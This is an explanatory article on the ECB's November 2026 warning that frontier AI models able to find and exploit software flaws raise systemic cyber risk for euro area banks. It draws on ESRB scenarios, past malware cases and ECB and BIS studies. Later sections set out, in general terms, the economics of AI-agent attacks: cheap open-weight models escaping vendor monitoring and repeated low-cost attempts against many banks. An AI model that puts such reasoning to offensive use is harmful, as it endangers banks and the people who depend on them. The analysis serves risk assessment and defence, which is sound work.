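# The ECB's November 2026 Warning on AI Cyber Capabilities and Systemic Risk

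## The ECB, cyberattacks and the meaning of systemic risk

Speaking by video to the Euro Finance Week in Frankfurt on 16 November 2026, Boris Vujčić, Vice-President of the European Central Bank (ECB), said that rapid progress in the cyber capabilities of AI models carries risks with systemic implications (trend.at, *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI*, 2026). He said such risks also arise because euro area banks and other financial firms depend on a small number of outside companies for critical services, above all information and communication technology (ICT).

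A model's cyber capability is its ability to find, exploit or repair weaknesses in computer systems. EU law defines "systemic", and most cyberattacks on banks, including some very expensive ones, fall well short of that definition.

### The authorities

The ECB deals with cyber risk in two capacities. As the central bank of the euro area, it analyses threats to the financial system as a whole and reports on them twice a year. In the foreword to its November 2026 *Financial Stability Review*, the bank wrote that rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few outside providers increase operational risk for companies and public authorities. The ECB usually follows this analysis with advice. In its press release on the November 2025 Review, for instance, it urged the authorities responsible for the stability of the whole system to keep existing capital buffers and limits on borrowers in place.

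As a supervisor, the ECB deals with banks individually. It directly supervises the significant institutions, which are the largest or most important banks in the euro area, while national authorities supervise the smaller ones under its general oversight. It inspects banks' IT on site, collects their reports of cyber incidents and can ask them to fix problems.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) has a broader remit than the ECB but weaker powers. It covers the whole EU and watches insurers, asset managers and clearing houses as well as banks. It issues warnings and recommendations to the authorities that can give orders to individual firms, but gives no such orders itself. The President of the ECB chairs the ESRB, as the law firm Linklaters notes in *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*. In July 2026, the ESRB issued a warning about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose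 models of their time, and on the same day ECB Banking Supervision sent a letter to the heads of significant banks. Malta's financial supervisor, the MFSA, then relayed the warning in *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System*.

This division of labour has a practical reason. A bank supervisor asks whether a particular bank could withstand an attack and recover from it. Fifty banks may each give a satisfactory answer and still all depend on the same supplier, so someone also has to look at them together.

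### From a flaw in software to an attack

Suppose two hundred banks use the same program to receive payment orders from business customers, and a mistake in its code would let an outsider in without a password. The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker could use. It may do no harm for years, but the danger becomes acute when somebody writes an exploit, the code or method that uses the flaw to gain access or cause damage. Because all the banks run the same program, one exploit may work against every bank that has no other barrier behind the program.

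The flaw is a zero-day if the program's maker does not yet know of it or has not yet fixed it. The name means that developers have "zero days" to deal with the problem before somebody can misuse it (Banco de España, 2026). Once the maker knows of the flaw, it can write an update that removes it, called a patch, and send the patch to the two hundred banks.

After a patch is released, banks remain exposed until they install it. A careful bank tests the patch first, because a faulty update to a payment program can stop payments just as an attack can. Meanwhile, attackers can study what the patch changes, work out the flaw it repairs, and use that flaw against banks that have not yet installed the patch. AI models make it easier to work back from a patch to the flaw, according to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026).

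Two malware outbreaks in 2017 followed this pattern in different ways. WannaCry encrypted the files on a computer and demanded $300 to unlock them. It exploited a Windows vulnerability that Microsoft had already patched, and its victims either had not installed the patch or were running versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. The ESRB's *Systemic cyber risk* (2020) reports that it infected about 230,000 computers in more than 150 countries within days, until a security researcher found an off switch in its code. The British health service lost access to computers and scanners, and car makers halted production.

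A month later, NotPetya spread partly through software updates, which had been the remedy for WannaCry. The attackers hid a back door in installation and update packages for M.E.doc, a program with some 400,000 users in Ukraine. NotPetya was disguised as ransomware, but its purpose was destruction, and victims could not have recovered their files by paying. It disabled the network of a large Ukrainian bank in less than a minute.

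The weak point in the M.E.doc case was a supplier, and European authorities had long been uneasy about suppliers. In 2018 the ESRB's cyber group surveyed its members about common weaknesses at the firms they oversee. Authorities from 14 countries replied, and all 14 reported that the industry did too little to monitor outside suppliers and the supply chain. In a supervisory speech, the ECB (2025) also said that a bank can suffer through its cloud provider or the power grid even if nobody has attacked the bank itself.

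### When an incident becomes systemic

The EU regulation that set up the ESRB defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. A large loss at one bank does not meet this definition by itself. It would also have to disrupt the financial system in a way that could seriously harm the households and companies that rely on it for payments, savings and credit.

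In 2018, criminals stole from Cosmos Bank in India by replacing the system that approves cash withdrawals with their own software. They withdrew 11 million dollars in 14,000 transactions across 28 countries within two hours, and fraudulent transfers brought the total loss to 13.5 million. Despite the sophistication of the attack, the ESRB found no spread beyond Cosmos and no threat to financial stability. Even the 81 million dollars stolen from the central bank of Bangladesh in 2016 was small relative to a financial system. The ESRB thought it hard to conceive of fraudulent transfers large enough to endanger stability. It considered attackers who want to destroy or disrupt far more dangerous than those who want money, since thieves generally need the system to keep working.

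For a cyber incident to become systemic it has to spread, and the ESRB distinguishes three channels:

- **Interrupted operations.** A bank that cannot process payments holds up the people and firms waiting for the money, including other banks.
- **Financial links.** Missed payments leave others short of cash, and losses at one institution weaken those that have lent to it or invested in it.
- **Loss of confidence.** Customers and lenders withdraw from institutions that have no technical fault at all, because they fear that the same thing could happen there.

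A hypothetical case in the 2020 report shows how the channels can reinforce one another. Before the nightly run of payment orders, staff at "Bank X", a large domestic bank, install an update from an outside supplier, and it corrupts the payment data. Technicians try to enter the orders by hand but miss the cut-off for updating balances, and the backlog grows. Cards, cash machines and online banking stop working. Small businesses lose revenue. Lenders demand higher interest from Bank X and then from other banks in the country, which foreign investors cannot easily tell apart from it. People on social media claim that a sophisticated cyberattack is under way, and the bank cannot refute them because it does not yet know what has gone wrong. Customers of healthy banks begin to withdraw their deposits. The initial fault is an accident, and uncertainty about it causes much of the later damage.

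"Bank Y" suffers a more severe attack. Attackers spend months inside its systems, tamper with its backups and recovery procedures, and then wipe the balances of a large number of accounts. The bank's continuity plans no longer work. Its central bank could lend it emergency cash, but such lending is meant for solvent banks facing temporary disruption, and both conditions are in doubt if the records may be permanently lost. Customers want to move their money elsewhere but cannot, because there is no reliable record of how much they have.

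In another of the ESRB's scenarios, attackers falsify prices and trading positions in commodity and futures markets. Traders pull out, prices drop and automatic sell orders push them down further. Markets might stop functioning for several days and some trading firms might fail, but the ESRB judged that the losses would probably not endanger financial stability unless the repercussions were extreme.

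On this account, an outage becomes a crisis when banks stop trusting each other to repay. Two banks that are *unable* to lend to each other because a system is down can often settle by hand, making the most urgent payments first and sorting out the rest later, as long as that trust holds. If they expect large losses, they become *unwilling* to lend, and these workarounds fail along with the normal procedures. A longer outage also gives rumours more time to spread, and a failure does more harm during a market panic than in a quiet week.

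The ESRB's *Mitigating systemic cyber risk* (2022) proposes that authorities decide in advance how much disruption is too much. They would set a "tolerance for disruption", the most disruption to an essential service that the financial system could absorb without a threat to its stability. They might express it in hours, volume of missed payments, number of customers affected or extent of damage to data. In setting it, they would assume that an incident has already happened, regardless of how likely it was. Authorities could then test large institutions against a severe but plausible attack and compare the results with this tolerance.

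The 2022 report also acknowledges that regulators designed most of their defences against financial crises to absorb financial losses, on the assumption that the computers would be working. The extra capital that helps a bank survive bad loans cannot restore a deleted account balance. The ESRB was equally worried that authorities in different countries might contradict one another in the first hours of an attack. It recommended that the three European Supervisory Authorities, the EU bodies for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets, set up an EU-wide framework for coordinating the authorities' response. Finextra's *ESAs establish framework to strengthen coordination in case of systemic cyber incidents* reports that they have since done so.

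The evidence behind both reports is only suggestive. As of January 2022 no cyber incident had impaired financial stability, although the number that banks reported to ECB Banking Supervision had risen by 54% in 2020. The case for a systemic danger therefore rested on scenarios, and in 2020 the ESRB did not calculate how long they would take to play out. Its strongest historical example was NotPetya, which it believed only a few circumstances had kept from becoming a systemic crisis. One was that the shipping company Maersk apparently recovered its data from a single server that happened to be offline. But this concerns what might have followed at a shipping company, and NotPetya affected no major financial institution outside Ukraine. Within Ukraine, it disrupted several banks, the central bank and major stock markets at the same time, a wider disruption than any theft had caused.

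### What changed in spring 2026

In spring 2026 the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI announced models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and other widely used software with little human help. The ESRB cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples. Both companies gave the models only to selected organisations, so that these could find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Before these models, discoveries of critical flaws in commercial software were fairly rare and took highly skilled specialists a lot of work. The ESRB now expects the time available to patch a flaw before a working exploit circulates widely to shrink from weeks to hours.

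In the earlier reports' terms, this makes it easier for an incident to begin at many institutions at once. With Bank X and Bank Y, the trouble began at a single bank and had to spread from there. Banco de España pointed out that faster exploitation on a larger scale could lead to more synchronised and extensive waves of attacks. The two hundred banks with the same payment program could then face the same exploit on the same night, while most of them were still testing the patch.

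## Vujčić's speech of 16 November 2026

Boris Vujčić had not yet joined the ECB when Anthropic and OpenAI announced these models. His predecessor as Vice-President, Luis de Guindos, told reporters shortly before his term ended in May that banks had to invest more in cybersecurity and that the authorities had to understand the new models much better. GDN Online reported that the ECB had by then spent weeks questioning banks about their preparedness.

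Vujčić became Vice-President of the ECB on 1 June 2026. He had governed the Croatian National Bank since 2012 and oversaw Croatia's entry into the euro area in 2023, according to *Boris Vujčić*, a short biography from the Frankfurt School. The Vice-President sits on the ESRB's General Board, so Vujčić was a member when the ESRB issued its warning about frontier AI models in July.

### The occasion

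Vujčić gave the opening address by video at the 29th Euro Finance Week, an annual gathering of bankers and investors in Frankfurt. The ECB published it as *Risks and resilience in the euro area financial system* (2026). The *Financial Stability Review* was due two days later, and the Vice-President customarily previews it at the opening session, as de Guindos said in his address a year earlier, *Financial stability in the euro area* (2025).

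Vujčić spoke mainly about how European companies raise money, not about cyber risk. "My key message today is that Europe needs more market-based finance," he said, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Vice-President Vujčić Ties Market Finance Push to Stronger Safeguards* (2026). He meant that companies should be able to raise more money from investors, through shares, bonds and funds, and depend less on bank loans. European policymakers blame a lack of investment in risky young companies for the continent's failure to develop new technology on the scale of the United States and China. Vujčić argued that if funds and other non-banks are to play a larger part, the safeguards for the whole financial system have to become stronger too.

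### Valuations, debt and non-banks

Vujčić said the ECB had been watching most of the risks in the Review for some time, but artificial intelligence and government debt stood out compared with a year earlier. On AI, he first discussed share prices, saying that investors were paying for "extraordinary earnings growth" that might not come. Relative to the size of the US economy, new share listings by technology companies could exceed the record set during the dot-com boom, and such surges have often coincided with market peaks. Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026) reports that he expected the leading US technology companies to invest a total of $5.5 trillion by 2030.

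He was also uneasy about how companies pay for this. Some keep the debt for data centres off their own balance sheets, which makes it harder for investors to see how much they owe. Others finance their own customers. For example, a chipmaker may invest in an AI lab that commits to buying its chips, so the chipmaker's own money funds part of its sales. If the lab fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

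Europeans are exposed to this risk through their savings. Euro area investment funds have bought many more shares and bonds of AI companies in recent years, and households have put a growing part of their savings into those funds, according to The Brussels Times' *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors* (2026). Vujčić warned that an "abrupt repricing" could set off withdrawals that force funds to sell assets. This can happen when a fund lets savers withdraw on any day but holds bonds that take weeks to sell at a fair price. If the bonds lose value and some savers leave, the fund has to sell quickly at low prices to pay them. Those sales lower the price of the same bonds in other funds, which can lead savers there to leave as well.

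The warning came in a week when investors were nervous and Anthropic, the developer of Claude Mythos, was about to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Its shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, while US and Asian markets fell sharply. Both of the ECB's concerns about AI applied to Anthropic, as a very highly valued investment and as the maker of a model that can break into computer systems.

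Vujčić pointed to the sharp rise in European government bond yields since the start of the war between the United States and Iran. Higher energy prices had raised inflation expectations, and investors increasingly doubted that some governments could sustain their debts. The companies building AI data centres borrow from many of the same investors as governments, so their demand for money could also raise borrowing costs for everyone else.

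In the Review, the ECB judged that banks could absorb shocks thanks to good profits, strong capital and ample liquidity, but it found more pronounced weaknesses at some non-banks. It also found that, as of June 2026, euro area banks had promised to lend €24.3 billion to 165 important companies in the AI supply chain and their subsidiaries, of which the companies had not yet drawn about €11 billion, according to EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026). The total leaves out some financing booked outside the euro area, but it is less than a tenth of one per cent of the roughly €30 trillion in assets that de Guindos had attributed to the banking sector a year earlier. A collapse in AI shares would therefore hurt banks mainly through markets and their dealings with funds, while a cyberattack could hit them directly, regardless of how much they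 had lent to AI companies.

### The cyber passage

The fullest account of Vujčić's remarks on cyber risk is a German-language report by the Austrian news agency APA, published by trend.at and based on an advance text of the speech. Vujčić acknowledges that the growing use of AI across finance undoubtedly offers considerable opportunities to work more efficiently, then describes its drawbacks.

One drawback is that banks, which already rely on a few ICT companies, become more dependent on a small number of technology providers. A bank that already rents computing power from one of a few large cloud companies may now rent its AI models from the same company, and an outage there would then stop both.

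The other drawback is a higher risk of attacks and breakdowns. Vujčić said that increasingly capable and autonomous AI systems increase the scale, speed and sophistication of cyberattacks. Scale matters most for the financial system, because an attack on many banks at once may leave no healthy institutions to take over their work.

He also said that social engineering, the use of deception to gain access to systems or information, is becoming more effective. Criminals trick people into revealing confidential information, such as passwords, or into unknowingly installing malicious software. A bank that fixes every known flaw in its software on the day the update appears can still let an intruder in if an employee believes a convincing message.

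His most contestable claim is that these developments could tilt the balance between attack and defence towards the attackers, "at least in the short term", because financial institutions may face higher costs and tighter constraints when they use AI to defend themselves. The argument depends on who can use the technology freely, and would hold even if AI were no better at attacking than at defending. A criminal group can try out a new model as soon as it gets hold of one, while a bank has to pay for the most capable models, follow its own rules on how staff may use them, and comply with financial regulation. If the price falls or the rules adapt, the disadvantage should shrink, which may be why Vujčić limited the claim to the short term. The ECB published a special study of this balance, Jonas Wendelborn's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), on the day he spoke.

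Banks will need capable AI models to keep up with attackers, and only a few companies make them. Strengthening their defences could therefore increase banks' dependence on those companies, which Vujčić also called a risk.

Vujčić probably meant that if an AI-assisted attack succeeded, the harm might spread well beyond the bank where it began. APA's German wording is stronger. In it, rapid progress in the cyber capabilities of AI models carries risks that "have" ("haben") systemic effects, which taken literally would mean that AI-assisted attacks are already disrupting the financial system. But Vujčić mentions no such disruption in the reported passage, and he describes the balance between attackers and defenders in terms of what could happen.

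Vujčić gave a total for AI investment, but his warning about cyber risk, as APA reported it, included no figures for attacks or losses and no example of a bank breached with the help of AI.

News outlets gave the passage different amounts of attention. APA focused its report on the cyber warning. The Brussels Times gave it one sentence in an article about share prices, and the Dow Jones report that Morningstar carried did not mention it.

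### What he asked policymakers to do

Vujčić made his requests in connection with non-bank finance, and the ones that Morningstar reports all concern funds:

- Investment funds should match the terms on which savers can withdraw to the time it takes to sell what the fund owns.
- Money market funds, which hold short-term debt and which many companies use much like a bank account, should keep larger reserves of liquid assets that they can actually use in a crisis.
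- For hedge funds, policymakers should consider limits on borrowing, or minimum margins and haircuts when the funds borrow against securities. A haircut of 5%, for example, means that a fund can borrow at most €95 against a bond worth €100.

These measures could help only indirectly, since none would make a bank harder to break into or quicker to restore after an attack. A money market fund with more cash can pay departing investors whether they leave because of falling prices or rumours about a hacked bank. But it can do so only while payment systems are working, and a severe cyberattack may have stopped them.

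The gap between warning and requests is partly due to the division of labour at the ECB, where the supervisory arm makes the demands on individual banks. The European Banking Authority made more practical recommendations in its risk assessment that November. It advised banks to detect and contain attacks faster, improve their recovery plans and share more information with one another. It also recommended threat-led penetration testing, in which specialists attack a bank as real intruders would. These recommendations appear in EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026).

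### The same event a year earlier

When de Guindos opened Euro Finance Week on 17 November 2025, he named three main vulnerabilities. Share prices were high and depended on a handful of large US technology companies. Several advanced economies had weak public finances. Companies exposed to tariffs might struggle to repay their loans. He mentioned AI once, as a reason those technology shares might fall, and did not mention cyberattacks or banks' reliance on outside IT providers.

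A year later, Vujčić treated AI as a threat in three ways: as an overpriced investment, a rival to governments for investors' money, and a tool for attackers. The models announced in spring 2026 are the obvious explanation for his concern about attackers.

Although he did not mention the danger in November 2025, the ECB's supervisors spoke publicly that year about banks' dependence on cloud providers, and the ESRB had been writing about systemic cyber risk since at least 2020. In 2026 the ECB gave the danger a more prominent place in its annual account of the main risks to the financial system. Until then it had been largely a subject for supervisors and specialists.

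De Guindos also said a crucial lesson of the global financial crisis was that a local shock can become systemic when markets combine heavy borrowing, opacity and complex links between institutions. He was talking about private markets, in which funds lend to or invest in companies away from public exchanges, and which had grown to more than €700 billion in the euro area. Vujčić's account of AI financing a year later included all three features. Borrowing plays little part in cyber risk, but opacity and links between institutions both matter, because banks share suppliers and often cannot see which companies those suppliers depend on.

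### The Review, Lagarde and the December speech

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2026* (2026), published on 18 November, listed cyber risk alongside AI valuations and financing, high public debt, energy disruptions, trade tensions and the weaknesses of non-banks. It largely agreed with Vujčić on cyber risk. It added that cheap autonomous tools may make attacks easier to launch, and that a single incident at an outside provider could spread across financial institutions. It also found that publicly disclosed cyberattacks had increased considerably in recent years, though the increase may partly reflect victims' greater willingness to disclose them.

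In the Review the ECB repeated its November 2025 advice that authorities keep existing capital buffers and limits on mortgage borrowers. It judged that the buffers, which banks build up in good times and may draw on in bad ones, were not holding back lending. Some countries are going further, including Croatia, which will raise its countercyclical buffer from 2% to 2.25% in October 2027. Authorities can vary this buffer with the credit cycle. Such capital would protect banks mainly against the market fall that Vujčić feared.

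Two days after the Review, ECB President Christine Lagarde went further than Vujčić, her deputy, who had not ranked cyber risk above other dangers. At the European Banking Congress in Frankfurt, she said the worry that "keeps me awake, and many of you awake as well" was "AI applied together with cyber threat". She described the attackers as anonymous and hard to trace, and suggested that "toxic states" might be financing some of them. However, she was describing her own fears, and she gave no estimate in the remark of how likely a systemic attack is.

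Her speech, which the ECB published as *Acting in time* (2026), was her last to the congress as President. She warned that "the cost of inaction is real". The ECB is not asking Europe to hold back from AI. It estimates that raising Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from about 5% to 15% by 2030 would take roughly €1.3 trillion of investment. More capacity in Europe might reduce dependence on foreign providers, although relying on a few large European providers could leave banks just as exposed to a single failure.

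Vujčić returned to the wider subject of systemic risk on 2 December at an ECB conference in Frankfurt, in his speech *Effective macroprudential policy in an uncertain world* (2026). Macroprudential policy is the set of rules, such as capital buffers and limits on mortgage lending, that protect the financial system as a whole. He said the conference "could hardly be more timely" because rising risks and increasingly complex challenges were testing the financial system's resilience. In July the ECB's Governing Council had left room to adjust the buffers if systemic risks changed persistently, provided banks did not become materially less resilient.

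## The ECB's study of AI and the balance between attackers and defenders

Vujčić's claim that AI may favour attackers in the short term closely matches the conclusion of a study the ECB published the day he spoke. *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*, a 14-page paper by Jonas Wendelborn, Sándor Gardó, Benjamin Klaus and Guido Pistorius, is one of three special features in the ECB's November *Financial Stability Review*.

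The study's four authors used records of past cyberattacks, AI models' cybersecurity test results, and comparisons of the models' costs, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). None of this data directly measures how often AI-assisted attacks on banks succeed. Their conclusion about the balance between attackers and defenders therefore depends mostly on an argument about costs.

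### The attack records

The records come from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by the University of Heidelberg. Its researchers go through more than 220 sources and 600 Twitter accounts every day. One edition of their data, the *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, contains 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. The ECB study uses records retrieved on 10 November 2026.

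The number of recorded attacks has risen considerably, but part of the rise may come from a change in what EuRepoC counts. It used to include only publicly reported incidents with a political dimension, such as an attack on a ministry or one by hackers working for a government. Since February 2023, it has also included every reported incident against critical infrastructure, which includes banks, whoever was behind it. If a criminal gang broke into a bank purely for money, the incident would usually be missing from the 2022 data but present in the 2024 data, so the figures for banks could rise even if criminals were no more active.

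EuRepoC's count soon rose, reaching 63 operations in April 2023 compared with a monthly average of 48. Its *Cyber Conflict Briefing April 2023* (2023) attributes the "striking increase" since February primarily to the wider rule, although it dates the rule change to March.

Reporting delays have the opposite effect on the latest figures. Some victims take months to discover or disclose an attack, so the most recent records are the least complete. These include the months since Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, which could show whether the new models made a difference.

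The database also leaves out many ransomware attacks by criminals who only want money. This is a serious gap, because cheap AI tools probably make the most difference to criminals who could not previously afford skilled hackers. Most unsuccessful attacks are missing too. EuRepoC (2023) includes a foiled operation only if the attackers at least got into the network, so the data cannot be used to calculate how often attacks succeed.

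Klaus and Wendelborn had acknowledged some of these problems a year and a half earlier in *Cyber threats to financial stability in a complex geopolitical landscape* (2025), which used the same database to study state-sponsored attacks. They wrote that the data probably did not fully represent the real threat, and that changes in reporting and disclosure rules could affect the trend. They found that state-sponsored attackers mostly wanted to steal data, but still considered states a particular danger to financial stability because states can put far more resources than criminals into preparing a disruptive attack.

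Cheap AI could narrow that difference. At a press conference on 18 November, Vujčić said that new models also make non-state actors better at hacking, as Journal du Net's *La BCE plaide pour une coopération accrue face aux cyberattaques* (2026) reports. He added that geopolitical considerations can restrain states. A government that disables a foreign bank risks retaliation, which an anonymous criminal group has less reason to fear.

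### How quickly Chinese models caught up

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. In a common type of cyber benchmark, an examiner plants a flaw in a program, and the model has to find it, exploit it and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. Harder tests, such as the one British researchers ran on Mythos in a simulated company network, require a long series of steps.

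The ECB study uses benchmark data extracted on 11 November. Test results from April had shown that advanced cyber capabilities arrived sooner than AI and cybersecurity specialists expected. Four months after Mythos was released, Chinese models matched it on the simpler tests, but only the most advanced models could manage the harder ones. US models generally led, Chinese models tended to catch up within months, and European models improved more slowly.

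Four months therefore measures how fast the simpler skills spread. It does not mean that anyone could download the equivalent of Mythos in August. If Mythos already solved nearly all the simple tasks, a weaker model could match its score without being nearly as good at a real attack, which requires linking many steps and changing course when one fails. *A Mythos moment* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, places the turning point where a model can do this reliably with little human help.

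An attacker with simple skills can still do a lot of damage if a bank leaves a well-known flaw open. WannaCry, for example, spread through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched.

The Chinese models are also harder to control. EconoTimes reports that they generally cost much less than American ones, and that many are open-weight, so users can download and modify them. US models are usually available only through the vendor, which can watch for suspicious activity and close an account. Once a criminal group has downloaded a model, its developer cannot take it back or see how the group uses it.

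Restricting access to a model like Mythos can thus give defenders a head start. This lasted about four months on the simpler tests, but how long it lasts for harder attacks is unclear. Banks can also use the cheap models, which the ECB authors consider well suited to large volumes of work and to tasks that don't need the best model available. For instance, a bank could have a cheap model read thousands of security alerts and use the expensive one only for the few that look serious.

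### Why attacking may cost less than defending

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a complete attack uses about 100 million tokens, the small units of text or code that a model reads and writes. At July 2026 prices, this would cost roughly $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos, about a fifth as much with other leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.5, and as little as $50 to $100 with cheap models such as DeepSeek. These prices are for an attempt, whether or not it succeeds, and Aldasoro and colleagues give no success rates for the cheap models.

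Low prices matter more when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task with little human direction. A criminal who once had to sit at a keyboard can start a hundred agents and come back later. A failed attempt costs the criminal perhaps $100, and they can then try another bank. Hacking also suits AI agents unusually well because it proceeds in steps, and the target computer returns error messages and other output that help the agent tell whether a step has worked.

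A bank has to protect all its systems all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a bank has 1,000 systems and has Mythos try to break into each of them once. At the BIS prices, this would cost between $5 million and $10 million, and the bank would need to repeat at least some of the tests whenever the software changed. The same tests with the cheapest models would cost $50,000 to $100,000 but might miss flaws that a better model would find. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that AI could shift the balance towards attackers even if both sides adopted it at the same pace.

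According to the ECB study, attackers and defenders are unlikely to move at the same pace. Besides the costs and constraints that Vujčić mentioned, the study points to regulation, which slows defenders' decisions. Before a bank lets an AI agent fix a flaw in a live payment system, for example, someone has to check that the change will not stop payments and take responsibility for it. The rules exist for good reasons, but the flaw stays open while the bank decides. Attackers do not have to worry about stopping payments, and some would welcome it.

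Much of this argument is about the cost of attempting an attack. The success rate matters as much as that cost, because a $50 attack that never works is worse value than a $10,000 attack that does.

### An illustrative calculation

If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, an attacker needs a hundred attempts on average to get one success. More generally:

**expected cost of one success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate**

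The example below uses prices from the middle of the BIS ranges, $75 for an attempt with a cheap model and $7,500 for one with Mythos. The success rates and the cost that detection adds are invented. Against a bank with weak defences, the cheap model succeeds in 1% of attempts and Mythos in 30%.

| The bank's defences | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | $75 ÷ 1% = $7,500 | $7,500 ÷ 30% = $25,000 |
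| Second barrier | $75 ÷ 0.1% = $75,000 | $7,500 ÷ 15% = $50,000 |
| Better detection | $500 ÷ 1% = $50,000 | $7,925 ÷ 30% = about $26,400 |
| Both | $500 ÷ 0.1% = $500,000 | $7,925 ÷ 15% = about $52,800 |

When defences are weak, the cheap model is the better buy even though it fails 99 times out of 100. Each attempt costs a hundredth as much as with the expensive model, so the cheap model only has to succeed more than a hundredth as often, or in more than 0.3% of attempts.

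The bank then adds a second barrier, such as a separate approval for anyone who tries to reach the payment system from another part of the network. The barrier stops nine out of ten of the cheap model's otherwise successful attacks, but only half of the expensive model's. The attacker's cheapest option now costs $50,000 instead of $7,500 and requires the expensive model, whose vendor may notice what the attacker is doing.

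Better detection raises the cost of each attempt, because the bank blocks the accounts and servers behind it and the attacker has to spend $425 to replace them. This makes the cheap model almost seven times as expensive to use but hardly affects the cost of using Mythos, so detection helps mainly against large numbers of cheap attacks. To stop a capable attacker, the bank has to lower the success rate. The surest way is to patch the flaw, which reduces the success rate by that route to zero.

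With a 1% success rate, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and it takes 299 attempts, costing $22,425, to raise the chance to 95%. The calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of working. If a model lacks a necessary skill, it may fail the thousandth time for the same reason as the first. This is why the ECB's finding about the harder tests matters. Against a well-defended bank, the cheap models' success rate may be close to zero, which would make their low price irrelevant.

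The cost of an attack deters some attackers more than others. A thief has no reason to spend $50,000 on a break-in that brings in $20,000, but a government that wants to disrupt a country's payments might consider $500,000 a low price.

Shared software also lowers the cost per bank of both attack and defense. If the attacker spends $25,000 developing an exploit that works against all two hundred banks using a payment program, the development cost is $125 per bank. The program's maker benefits from the same scale, since a single patch can protect all two hundred.

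### The case that AI favours defenders

Defenders have several advantages that people who make the cost argument tend to underrate. The maker of a program has the source code, the design documents and the people who wrote it. It can have an AI model check the code and documents for mistakes, while an outsider often has to probe the finished product without knowing how it works inside.

The maker can also search the program for flaws before releasing it, and remove any it finds before a bank installs the software. Its searches are private, so nobody blocks its accounts after a failed attempt. A cheap model that finds a serious flaw once in a hundred tries is as useful to the maker as to a criminal, and perhaps more so, because the maker can run it every night on code that no outsider has seen.

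The qualities that make hacking suitable for AI also help with defence. The logs and error messages that guide an attacking agent can help a defending one recognise an intrusion and fix the weakness that allowed it. Banks and software makers are also generally richer than criminals and can buy the best models legally, provided the developer gives them access.

The Firefox web browser offers some evidence that this is already happening. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the number of security flaws its developers fixed each month rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos. They leave open whether the pace will last or fall as the developers run out of flaws to fix. A fall for that reason would suggest that a widely used program contains a limited number of flaws that current models can find, and that its developers can remove most of them. That would be very good news for defenders, though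 a better model might then find new flaws.

Investors' reaction to Mythos is consistent with this optimistic account, but also with others. Shares in several cybersecurity companies fell sharply after the announcement, even though one might expect a more dangerous world to increase demand for their products. Many observers thought investors feared that AI would make those products obsolete. Aldasoro and colleagues mention a more benign possibility, that companies will need fewer outside products because AI strengthens their own defences. A few days of share prices are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

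Security researchers publish newly discovered software flaws in a public catalogue and score each for severity. The number they rate as critical rose from about seven a day in 2018–21 to ten a day in 2022–25, and to almost 20 a day between the start of April and mid-May 2026. This trend is harder to interpret. Defenders may be finding old flaws faster, which would be good in the long run. Programmers may also be producing more faulty code with the help of AI, and the software industry has grown. Whatever the cause, banks running the affected software have to deal with each newly published flaw, which criminals can also read about.

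Firefox is also an easier case than a bank because its developers write the browser and can send updates straight to its users. Banks buy much of their software from other companies, often cannot see the code, and have to wait for the supplier to find and fix a flaw. Then they have to test and install the patch, which can be slow. Knowing the code and searching it early mainly helps the supplier, and the bank benefits only after the supplier has used those advantages.

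Aldasoro and colleagues expect companies to invest too little in finding and disclosing flaws, because a company that finds a flaw in widely used code pays for the search, while most of the benefit may go to others who use it. Many software makers pay outside researchers who report flaws, but most of these programmes are reducing their payments now that AI can do some of the work.

### The short run and the long run

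For the next year or so, the evidence favours the ECB's view that attackers may have the advantage, mainly because many banks have weaknesses to fix. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual assessment found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of the banks it supervises, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. Some deficiencies may be minor, so the 92% figure does not mean that an AI agent could break into nine out of ten banks.

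The evidence still lacks a success rate for cheap models against real banks. The BIS prices therefore show that attacks have become cheap to attempt, but not how much cheaper successful attacks have become. The attack records cannot provide that rate because they omit most failures and many criminal attacks. They also contain little information about AI. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that breach data reveal more about the type of incident than about the tools behind it, because attackers do not report what they used. The ECB study's wording, that the imbalance *could* leave defenders at a disadvantage, is about as strong as this evidence allows.

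The long run looks better for defenders, at least in software. New programs should contain fewer flaws if their makers routinely search them with the best models before release. Controlled access could also help protect existing programs if their makers use the head start to find flaws and their customers install the patches in time. A cheap model that catches up four months later would then find fewer flaws to exploit, but if the patches take six months to reach the banks, the flaws would still be open when it arrives.

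Old, unmaintained systems and social engineering will remain problems. According to the BIS paper, whether attackers or defenders win depends on who has access to the most advanced models, who can afford the computing power to run them, and what each side stands to gain. Governments and companies can change all of these, so the technology alone does not determine the outcome.

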